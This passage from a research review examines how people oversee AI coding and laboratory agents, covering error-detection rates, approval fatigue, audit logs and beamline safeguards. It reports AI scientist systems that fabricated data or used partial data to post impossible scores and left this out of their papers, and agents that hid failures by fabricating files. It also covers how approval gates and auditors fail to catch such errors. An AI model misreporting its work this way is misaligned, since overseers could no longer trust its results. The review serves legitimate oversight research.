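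Detection depended heavily on the error. Participants fixed 75 percent of the errors in the billing task and 8 percent of those in another task, although the agent worked the same way in both. None of the changes He and colleagues made to the level of automation affected people's judgment nearly as much. This supports checkability as a rival predictor. A medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that people defer more to an AI tool the harder its output is to corroborate.

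Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no indication that they had missed an error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden errors they failed to fix. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points higher on the task where they fixed the error. Asking staff whether they checked a result more or less carefully than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure of it.

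Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the level of automation, so their study can't test predictions 1 to 3. Some of their results bear on prediction 4 (high reliability lowers checking). Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success can make people less careful, but those 11 cases come from only six people, and the agent's overall error rate never changed.

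In the life-support simulation, by contrast, students who saw one early failure kept checking at a high rate for the rest of the session. They worked with the same system throughout, while each programmer moved on to a new function that could fail in new ways. Remembering that the agent had been wrong may not have helped the programmers decide what to test next.

The effects of more detailed feedback may last longer. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked no more often than before, but more of their checks exposed the error. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without the feedback.

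### Wrong advice from a copilot

The detection rates for agents are little evidence about levels of automation without similar rates for copilots, although around half sounds poor. The closest figures come from trials with doctors, because doctors read the tool's answer and then make the decision, as copilot users do.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) tested 46 physicians who worked in dermatology, nearly all of whom had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

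In 48 cases, a physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65 percent). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where the model's sources seemed irrelevant or unconvincing, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support the model.

| Did a source seem to support the model? | Adopted the model's right answer after being wrong | Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong |
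| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 77% | 35% |
| No | 34% | 92% |

Sources should help readers check an answer. Here they helped physicians decide when to accept good advice, but they also made bad advice more persuasive. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because the physicians themselves rated them. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see a source as supporting the model.

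The physicians' 65 percent is higher than most of the rates for finished agent work, although people using the checklist in the second Magentic-UI study matched it. This gap can't support prediction 1, that copilot users do better, because Chanda and colleagues made every physician commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and the figure covers only cases where that first answer was right. A copilot user normally sees the tool's answer first and may never form their own. The physicians and programmers also did completely different jobs. Still, the gap suggests that a scientist might write down the trend she expects before she opens an agent's plot.

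Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which physicians could consult language-model advice that contained errors for one group and was error-free for the other. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the tool as ChatGPT-4o. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice and about 14 percentage points lower in the other. Both groups had AI advice, so the drop measures the harm done by the errors, not the effect of exposure to AI, as the newsletter claims. The drop doesn't show how many of the errors the physicians noticed.

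Long experience protects people against wrong AI suggestions more than AI training seems to, but far from enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The tool was simulated and was not based on a language model, but reading mammograms was part of the radiologists' regular work.

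In apparent contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7 percent among pathologists who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments. The 560 include every assessment made with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, so a low rate may only mean that the tool was usually right. If Chanda and colleagues had counted this way, they would have reported 23 harmful changes in 736 decisions, or 3 percent, for the same physicians who gave up a third of their correct answers when the model's answer was wrong.

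Time pressure did not change the pathologists' 7 percent figure, but it made the resulting errors larger. None of these medical trials compared advice limited to an analysis of the evidence with advice that also included a recommended answer, so prediction 2 still depends on the older experiments with pilots and military decisions.

### What these participants can show about laboratory staff

Skill in the subject clearly matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, but the pattern is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A laboratory should therefore expect a materials scientist to catch more errors in a materials analysis than a student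 would, but shouldn't assume that using agents every day will help her catch more.

The stakes also differ. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. At the participants' hourly rate, that is worth about 22 seconds of work, so by the cost rule a longer check wasn't worth their time. A scientist with a paper or a week of measurements at stake has much more reason to check. Crowd workers may therefore detect a smaller share of errors than scientists would in important laboratory work.

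These experiments could also overstate how closely people check routine work. Participants had only one task, and the researchers often asked them directly whether the result was correct. Several people in the Magentic-UI studies said they wouldn't make the same effort in everyday life. Laboratory staff have other work to do while an agent runs, and in the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored less well when they had other duties.

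Some findings depend less on who took part. In the currency task, participants could approve each action, but the screen had no button for adding the missing sale. An expert might have been more likely to notice that the sale was missing, but could not have added it from that screen either. Results about what an interface shows or allows should therefore carry over to a laboratory better than the percentage of people who noticed a problem.

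The errors themselves may carry over less well. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) criticises controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. An experimenter needs to know the right answer to plant a wrong one, and research questions often have no known right answer. Even the aquarium question had several defensible answers, because ticket prices changed from day to day and participants wanted to use different ones. Two physicists could disagree in the same way about a background range. Agents have also improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, and better agents probably make fewer errors that a quick look would reveal.

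A laboratory could settle much of this with its own staff and data by running the same agent with and without approvals and planting two kinds of error, wrong actions shown on the screen and necessary actions missing from it. If staff caught 45 percent of errors without approvals and 65 percent with them, the laboratory would need roughly 95 runs with a planted error in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each person checked several runs, because someone who checks one run carefully tends to check the others carefully too.

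## Observations of agents in use at software teams and laboratories

In the experiments above, people worked with an agent for an hour or two, and researchers often asked them whether its result was right. Records of ordinary use cover months of work that people chose for themselves. Nobody planted errors in that work, so the records can show when people intervene but not how many errors they miss. Software teams have the most complete records, because a coding agent logs every command it runs and developers' version-control systems keep every change to the code.

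### How supervision changes with experience

Before August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked its user to approve each action by default. Users could instead switch approvals off and interrupt the agent when they saw a problem, which moved it from level 5 to about level 7 on the ten-level scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervised it. A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and the next time the agent stops.

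| Users | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Turns that the user interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | about 20% | about 5% |
| Experienced | over 40% | about 9% |

The new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and automatic approval passed 40 percent at around 750 sessions.

Experienced users may be monitoring less, or they may have replaced step-by-step approval with selective intervention. Anthropic favours the second explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

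Some of the increase would happen even if nobody's attention changed. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Let *a* be the percentage of turns that users interrupt when approval is automatic and *m* the percentage when it is manual, and suppose that neither changes with experience. If all sessions have about the same number of turns, then

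0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5 (new users)

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9 (experienced users)

The solution is *a* = 21 and *m* = 1. The change of setting could therefore explain the whole increase only if users interrupted 21 times as often with automatic approval as without it. That difference seems too large, so experienced users probably also became more willing to interrupt or, as Anthropic suggests, gave the agent harder tasks.

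Users interrupt agents for many reasons besides catching an error. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct or inform the agent mid-task in about 3 percent of turns. The log doesn't show whether they were checking the agent's work in the 91 percent of turns they didn't interrupt.

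Less checking can also be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits prediction 4, that high reliability lowers checking. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of the agent per instruction and succeeded more often. Experts may therefore use more automation partly because they give better instructions.

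Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in 87 percent of the actions its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but each extra step is another chance for an error.

### Approval fatigue

People who face one approval prompt after another may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss this *approval fatigue* and connect it to the out-of-the-loop problem. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's work and judge each request, often faster than anyone could read the material. Their position paper argues for this account but does not measure the effect.

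Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little about how closely users checked the prompts, because a user who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would also approve nearly everything if dangerous commands were rare.

Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

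The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People who click quickly see more prompts, which could explain part of the decline during a session. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous. In two of the experiments described earlier, people recognised about half of the errors in an agent's finished work, even though those errors were much better hidden.

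This weakens prediction 3 (approval gates preserve detection). A gate with a low detection rate still stops some actions, but it may not stop many. In the earlier example of an agent with a 2 percent chance of error at each of 12 steps, 21.5 percent of runs are flawed without any checking. A gate at every step with a detection rate of 13.6 percent lowers that to 18.9 percent.

Approving the prompts without reading them carefully may be reasonable on average. Suppose, with invented figures, that one command in a thousand would cause ten hours of damage and that careful reading catches half of these. Reading then saves an average of 18 seconds per prompt, so anyone who needs 30 seconds to work out what a command does would lose more time than they saved. If the agent asked only about the riskiest twentieth of its commands, and these included all the dangerous ones, reading would save an average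 of six minutes per prompt.

According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had already either used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In August 2026 the company changed the default on its plans for individuals and teams, so that a program now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The approval rates above therefore come from a setup that many users no longer have.

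### More scrutiny for plans

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. A rejection may only mean that the user had a new idea, but it at least suggests that they had read the plan.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish its plan and move on to carrying it out, though such actions made up only 0.1 percent of all the agents' actions. Users may interrupt there partly because the agent pauses for them, but a plan is also easy to correct, since no code has changed yet.

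*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who deliberately did most of their supervision during planning so that they would have less to do later. They asked agents to help find missing details, had several agents draft plans, and looked at where the drafts differed. They also wrote down what the agent should not attempt. They kept the plan in front of the agent throughout, because agents tended to lose track of a project's direction over time.

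In the framework's terms, these developers keep the agent at level 5 for the plan and level 7 for the steps. This works well if the agent does what the plan describes. In interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, several treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and judged the result by how good the plan seemed. One said of the steps that followed, "I don't care what it does in between." Most of the developers never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They usually gave it small, short tasks, so watching would have gained them little. On an hour-long task, the same habit would leave many more decisions unseen.

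The interviewees also tended to accept code once it passed its tests, but tests can miss errors. For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built 500 changes to existing programs that each broke a documented rule but passed every existing test. One change replaces exact matching with similarity in meaning, so the same answers get different scores. They also warn that an agent can drop incomplete records and so change which population an analysis describes. A scientist whose agent dropped three X-ray files would have the same problem, and couldn't detect it from a sensible plan or a successful run.

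How closely the 17 developers checked the agents' work depended heavily on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is consistent with the cost rule, since *L* is much larger for shared code. The cost *c* also rose with each correction, because the developer had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else while fixing the first problem.

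Reading every line was a weak check when the developer didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. The developer admitted to being no judge of Go, then said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The verification ratio for that review was 1, but the developer was probably unlikely to notice a subtle error.

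### Corrections after the agent has finished

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, developers interrupted 4.5 percent of the agent's turns, but after 45.7 percent they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent had written nearly all of the code or only some of it. That counts against prediction 1 (monitoring falls as the degree of automation rises), but the quality of the finished code suggests that monitoring does fall. The table divides sessions by who wrote the code that users finally saved to the project.

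| Author of the saved code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that users kept | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person only | 25.0% | not applicable | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| Agent (at least 99%) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

When the agent wrote almost everything, users complained as often as in other sessions but let through about three times as many security flaws per line as when they shared the writing. They may have complained only about the flaws they could see. They also kept a larger share of the agent's lines, perhaps because the lines were better or, as Baumann and colleagues point out, because users looked at them less closely.

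The tasks varied across these sessions, so the differences may come from the kind of project. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and two types of warning made up 46 percent of them. A language model classified which messages counted as pushback, and its labels matched those of human judges on only 79 of 100 test messages.

Pushback was most common, at 74 percent, in work on the visible parts of websites and apps and in one other topic that came mostly from a single project. Mistakes such as a misplaced button are easy to see, so this result fits the idea that how easily people can check the work matters more than the level of automation. However, agents may also be worse at that kind of work.

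The collection also leaves out many failures, because nobody saved the log when a developer gave up on a session and threw away everything the agent had written. The people who noticed the worst problems may therefore be missing from the data.

### An experiment at the Advanced Light Source

Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run code, compare versions and review them before release. Where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to move from approving actions to intervening selectively. Much laboratory work is this hard to check. Agents are likely to become more common in laboratories, since the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to use them to automate research workflows.

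Most published accounts of laboratory agents come from the people who built them and describe a few successful runs. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, by Thorsten Hellert and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is one of the most detailed. Their assistant is used at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron with more than 40 beamlines, where any interruption of the beam usually means at least half an hour of lost time.

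The user wanted to know whether changing the gap between certain magnets in the ring altered the height of the beam, and whether the result depended on the direction of the change. The magnets are part of devices that produce X-rays for the beamlines. From one typed request, the assistant worked through the following steps:

1. It rewrote the conversation as a clear task and selected the tools it would need.
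2. It wrote a complete plan, which the user could inspect before any tool ran.
3. It worked out which control-system channels "gap" and "beam size" referred to, using a database of about 10,000 channels, and fetched three days of stored readings.
4. It wrote and ran a script to find the largest and smallest gap each device had used.
5. It wrote a second script to move each device through 30 gap settings and back, waiting five seconds at each and measuring the beam five times. This script could change the machine, so it needed an operator's approval.
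6. It plotted the measurements and saved the scripts, data and logs.

The assistant therefore worked at about level 7 when it gathered and analysed data and at level 5 when it moved the magnets. By default it could read from the control system but not write to it. The underlying software also lets a facility set a safe range for each channel and list channels that the agent may never change. These limits apply even if an operator approves a bad command.

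This arrangement avoids much of the approval fatigue seen with coding agents, because the operator gets few prompts and each one concerns an action that could disturb the beam. But the approval gate protects the machine better than it protects the accuracy of the result. If the assistant had chosen the wrong channel for beam size in step 3, the script in step 5 could still have been safe, and an operator checking for safety would have been right to approve it.

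The final plot might not have revealed the mistake either. As the researchers expected, it showed that beam size did not depend on the direction of movement. A channel unrelated to the magnets could have produced the same result. Someone could check this from the saved files, but the researchers did not report how many errors the assistant made or who caught them.

Preparing the experiment by hand would normally take several hours, and the assistant did it in a few minutes. If an expert then spent 20 minutes checking the channel names and the script, the laboratory would still save most of that time. The expert could do some of the checking during the measurement, which took about an hour, but the magnets would already be moving by then.

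In the COSMIC-Scattering beamline session that *Lightfall* describes, the user left other choices to the software. The request allowed default values for any settings it did not mention. The agent's permissions depended on who had logged in, and only a staff login gave it the tools to change devices. Afterwards, the platform wrote every tool call and the scan's identity into the beamline's logbook so that someone could reconstruct the scan. The record shows which default the agent used, but readers must judge for themselves whether it suited the sample.

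### Limits and gates at Argonne

Facilities have considerable freedom to decide where people must review an agent's work. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A program that moves hazardous materials might well qualify. One that could choose a wrong background range in an X-ray analysis probably would not, so it is mainly up to the laboratory and the scientist how closely to check its work.

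At Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, Du and colleagues recommend building safety limits into the tools that carry out the agent's commands, rather than relying on the agent to keep the equipment safe. The tools should prevent motors from moving too far, reject new commands while an instrument is busy, and limit which commands the agent can send and how fast. An operator must be able to take over immediately. The agent should also wait for approval before it changes an instrument's state or does anything irreversible.

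Their advice on tool design could also reduce approval fatigue. If an agent needs images from several spots on a sample, they recommend giving it one tool that takes the whole set. With separate tools for the motors, shutter and detector, the scientist might have to approve dozens of small commands. Judging whether the agent has chosen the right spots is also easier than judging whether a motor should move to 12.4 millimetres.

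Du and colleagues say the software that carries out an agent's commands must separately record what happened. A facility should not accept the agent's plan, its memory of an earlier approval or its message that it has finished as that record. They also want experts to review anything the agent proposes to remember before other users depend on it. Otherwise, one scientist's uncorrected mistake could become part of the agent's instructions for the next experiment.

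One of the assistants that Argonne staff use reduces synchrotron data, turning raw detector images into curves that scientists can interpret. According to *APEXA* (2026), a user can start the whole process with a single request. The assistant works out the detector's position from the instrument's records, calibrates it and processes a series of measurements taken at different exposures. It rejects physically impossible calibrations without human input.

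That automatic check is not affected by fatigue, but it can only catch errors that break a known physical rule. The calculated distance to the detector stayed within 0.02 millimetres across the series, so the process was consistent. But if the instrument's records contained the wrong starting value, the calculated distances might agree with one another and all be wrong. A person who had measured the distance separately would be much more likely to discover the error.

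Each task used to assess the assistant is also labeled with the consequence of a wrong action: none, wasted computing, lost beam time or damaged equipment. These labels roughly approximate *L* in the cost rule, and a facility could use them to decide which actions need approval. They don't account for the harm of publishing a wrong result. An analysis of stored data could get one of the two lowest labels, even though an error in it might lead to a retraction.

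### Fewer people and fewer approvals

Agents can also change who is present to notice an error. An autonomous X-ray experiment, in which software decides where to measure next, normally takes three experts to run, one each for data collection, analysis and optimisation. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one scientist supervised a team of agents that did this work. Setting up even a basic experiment had previously taken about six hours. With the agents, a basic version took 51 minutes in the second session, including the time to connect them to the beamline, and a more advanced version took 100 minutes in the third.

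The scientist could talk to each agent, read its scripts and look at its figures. The system kept every message between the agents and the scientist for later auditing. But three people have more chances to notice a mistake than one. If each person independently caught 40 percent of errors, three would catch 78 percent. Real specialists don't look equally hard at one another's work, so the loss from having only one person is probably smaller. None of the four levels-of-automation predictions covers this loss, because each is about the same person using different tools.

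A microscope agent shows how a laboratory might loosen its supervision gradually. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes an agent that prepares the tip of a microscope that can image single atoms. At first the agent had to ask permission before acting. The operator taught it how to reshape the tip and apply voltage pulses, and it stored these lessons. The operator then gave it more freedom.

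In the run that completed this training, a person still had to send two messages to steer the agent. In two other runs, the agent produced a usable tip from the opening instruction alone. This resembles the change among experienced Claude Code users, who gave up approvals but still stepped in. Reduced supervision was probably easier to justify here because a good tip is easy to recognise from the individual atoms in the image. A scientist who relaxed her supervision of an agent's background ranges wouldn't get such a clear sign that the work was still good.

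### Approvals and undetected errors

The clearest cases of caught errors in these laboratory accounts are the impossible calibrations that software rejected. The two steering messages at the microscope may also have been corrections, although a person can steer an agent that hasn't made a mistake. Researchers mostly write up runs that worked, so a short list of errors doesn't mean that staff caught everything.

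Better logs alone wouldn't solve this. Suppose two laboratories each record 200 agent runs, of which staff approved 196 and rejected 4. At the first laboratory, the agent made 4 errors and staff caught them all. At the second, it made 40 errors and staff caught 4. Staff caught 100 percent of the errors at the first laboratory and 10 percent at the second, but the logs are identical because they don't record errors that nobody noticed.

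A laboratory could also use the time between a request and its approval to find approvals that were certainly given without checking. Someone who approves an 80-line script after three seconds hasn't read it. A long delay is much harder to interpret, since the person may have studied the script or been away from their desk, so the laboratory couldn't count the remaining approvals as careful reviews.

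Laboratories could adapt Anthropic's test to measure detection directly. The software would occasionally show an operator a false request, such as a clearly wrong magnet setting, and record the answer without sending any command to the machine. Staff would need to know that such tests happen, which would probably make some of them read every request more carefully. The measured detection rate would then be higher than before the tests began, but the laboratory would keep that benefit in its real work if the tests continued.

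## Where the framework's assumptions about the operator fail

A fake request for a clearly wrong magnet setting is a fair test of an operator because she knows what a normal setting looks like, sees the request before anything moves, and could set the magnet herself. The levels-of-automation framework grew out of work with people in her position. Its experiments also relied on failures that happened at a definite moment and on a level of automation that someone other than the operator had chosen. Language-model tools often violate all five assumptions, but some violations weaken the framework's predictions much more than others.

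### Reports that the agent writes itself

In the Berlin life-support simulation, students could check the aid's diagnosis because the readings came from the simulated spacecraft, not from the aid. When the aid was wrong about the nitrogen flow, the display still showed the true flow. The verification ratio depends on such independent readings.

Someone who hands a data analysis to an agent may have only the agent's own account of it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how much such accounts leave out. They ran two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research question and return a finished paper. The systems had to build a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have appeared in the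 underlying models' training data.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data, the examples held back to measure how well a program has learned. A program that has found the right rule then scores only about 80 or 70 percent, because its answers don't match the flipped labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97 percent or more in four of its 20 runs. It got these scores by making up its own data or using only part of the data supplied, not by seeing the test labels, and it sometimes left this out of the paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. Luo and colleagues knew that 100 percent was impossible because they had flipped the labels themselves, but to anyone else it would look like a very good result.

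Both systems also choose which of their experiments to write up. The researchers took sets of five candidate projects and swapped the test scores, so that the project with the worst training results had the best score on the test data. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that project before the swap, but picked it 49 percent of the time afterwards. Choosing by test score inflates the published result, since one of several candidates may do well by luck, and readers of the finished paper see only the chosen project.

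Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could find such flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained that flaw. The auditor, another language model, received either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of every step.

| Flaw | Found from paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, logs and code |
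| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsuitable choice of test sets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused performance measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best test results reported | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time. If one project in ten had a flaw, it would still flag about 27 sound projects along with 8 flawed ones in every hundred, so a scientist who followed up each alarm would usually find no flaw.

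A human auditor might do better or worse than the language model, which had instructions describing the flaw it was looking for. A scientist usually wouldn't have those instructions, but she would know more about her own subject. The researchers also planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, so those logs recorded the flaws accurately.

The framework partly accounts for this, because its upper levels rank machines by how much they report. An agent that returns only a paper, with whatever details it happens to include, is at about level 9. Adding a log that the user can consult brings it down to level 8, so the auditor's improvement is in the direction the framework predicts. But the levels depend on whether a machine informs the person, not on whether the information is right. An agent that always states its background range, but states the wrong one, is still at level 7. Mitchell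 and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or replacing a source they couldn't reach.

Separate software can record what an agent did, as Du and colleagues recommend at Argonne's X-ray source, but the user must still find the step that matters. Sun and colleagues tested whether eight language models could find it in records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models had to name the decision that the user should check. Their agreement with the correct answer ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sorting each record into activities and the evidence for them improved the scores of seven of the eight models, but none scored above 0.52.

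These scores measure how well models detect the decisions, not how well people do. The researchers built the test from users' complaints, so users had already caught every decision in it. Those users knew what they wanted, while the models had to infer it from the record. A complete log may therefore be much less useful to a colleague who audits the run than to the person who requested the run. The test also excludes decisions that users missed, which may well be harder to find.

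### Errors without a moment of failure

The framework's central trade-off is based on the assumption that automation is either working or failing. This makes sense for an aid that gives 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one. A language model's failures are rarely so clear-cut, because most of its output may be right and the faulty part reads like the rest.

Some faults don't show up in a single run. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory a list of 20 test sets in random order and asked it to choose four and justify the choice. In 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. Any one of those choices could have been sensible, so a scientist who reviewed a single run would have had little reason to object. The order in which the instructions listed two equally good performance measures also mattered. When one measure came first, the system used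 only that one in all 20 runs. When the other came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs.

Partial errors also make the detection rate harder to define. Suppose an agent summarizes a paper in ten statements. One is false, two are true but misleading, and the reader objects only to the false one. Her detection rate is 100 percent if only false statements count as errors and 33 percent if misleading ones count too. A laboratory could make either its copilot or its agent look safer by changing what counts as an error, particularly if one of them produces longer output with more borderline statements.

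Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting errors that nobody could dispute. For each of the 500 rule-breaking software changes described earlier, Sun and colleagues wrote a test that the original program passed and the changed one failed. Real decisions are less clear-cut, but reviewers still agreed on 93 of the 100 coding sessions. They were judging drafts an AI had helped prepare, which is much easier than finding the decisions unaided.

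Researchers can therefore still test the framework's predictions on definite errors, but the results may not apply to choices that are merely questionable, such as an unusual background range.

### Users who change the level

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their guide for designers, who choose the level of automation before the operator starts using the system. Feng and colleagues, writing 25 years later, still leave that choice mainly to the developer. They propose that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

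A certified maximum level of automation would still leave users free to choose among the lower levels. Users of coding agents already turn approvals on and off within a session, and a scientist can ask a model for advice in one message and ask it to do the whole task in the next.

If users choose the level of automation, the people at each level may differ in other ways. In a hypothetical example, a careful scientist inspects 80 percent of the relevant information whether approvals are on or off, and a hurried colleague always inspects 20 percent. Each does 100 runs, with approvals on for 75 of the careful scientist's and 25 of the hurried colleague's. The average share inspected is then 65 percent with approvals on and 35 percent with them off, although neither person checks less when they are off. If the laboratory concluded that approvals make people check more and made approvals compulsory,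 neither person would check any more than before.

Human-factors researchers have long known that levels can change during a task. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied how such shifts affect operators. A researcher can also record the level of each turn, rather than one level for the whole tool, and compare the same person with approvals on and off. That comparison could still mislead, because people may turn approvals off when the work looks easy. Assigning the setting at random, as He and colleagues did with everyday tasks, removes this problem. Changing levels are therefore a serious difficulty for studying monitoring through usage logs, but a fairly small one for the theory.

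### Reading afterwards

Operators in the older experiments watched a process while it ran, whereas agent users mostly read the finished result between other jobs. At a beamline, someone still has to check before the magnets move, but checking most analyses of stored data can wait.

Reading afterwards has one clear advantage. A saved log will still be there tomorrow, and a colleague can read it too.

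The trouble is its length. The records in Sun and colleagues' 100 coding sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading one would take about two hours and forty minutes. Few people would read all of it, since much of a log is code and program output. But finding the right passage seems to get harder as the record grows. Three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third. (The longer sessions may have been harder in other ways as well.)

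A person who reads afterwards also has to decide which reports to open. Suppose a scientist gets 20 reports a week and has three hours to check them, and suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that a five-minute skim finds 40 percent of the errors and a thirty-minute review finds 80 percent. If the errors are spread evenly, she could:

- review six reports fully and accept the other 14 unread, which catches 24 percent of all errors
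- skim 17 reports and review three fully, which catches 46 percent

A laboratory that counted only complete reviews would prefer the worse plan.

Defenders of the framework can fairly say that complacency research was about divided attention from the beginning. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency only in people who had other work to do, and agent users nearly always have other work. That is good reason to expect poor checking, but less reason to expect the level of automation to matter, because a person with two spare minutes will skim ten pages from a copilot as quickly as ten pages from an agent.

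### Work the user could not do

Measuring return-to-manual performance assumes that people could already do the job by hand. The Berlin students had learned to diagnose every fault before they used the aid. Agents let people do work they never learned to do, as with the safety expert at Argonne whose Python script was written by a model. Someone in that position has no manual skill to lose, so a return-to-manual test would show no harm from automation.

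Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn new kinds of tasks through an agent may never gain the knowledge needed to supervise it. Feng and colleagues add that involving users in material too complex for them to understand may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. A laboratory that makes every user approve every step may therefore get worse results from some users.

Conventional automation also does things that no operator could. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cites airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which have to act before a person could respond. Nobody expects a driver to check an anti-lock brake, but these devices each do one narrow job, and Shneiderman stresses that they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring once in wide use. When an agent writes a new script for every request, nobody can have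 tested that script in advance.

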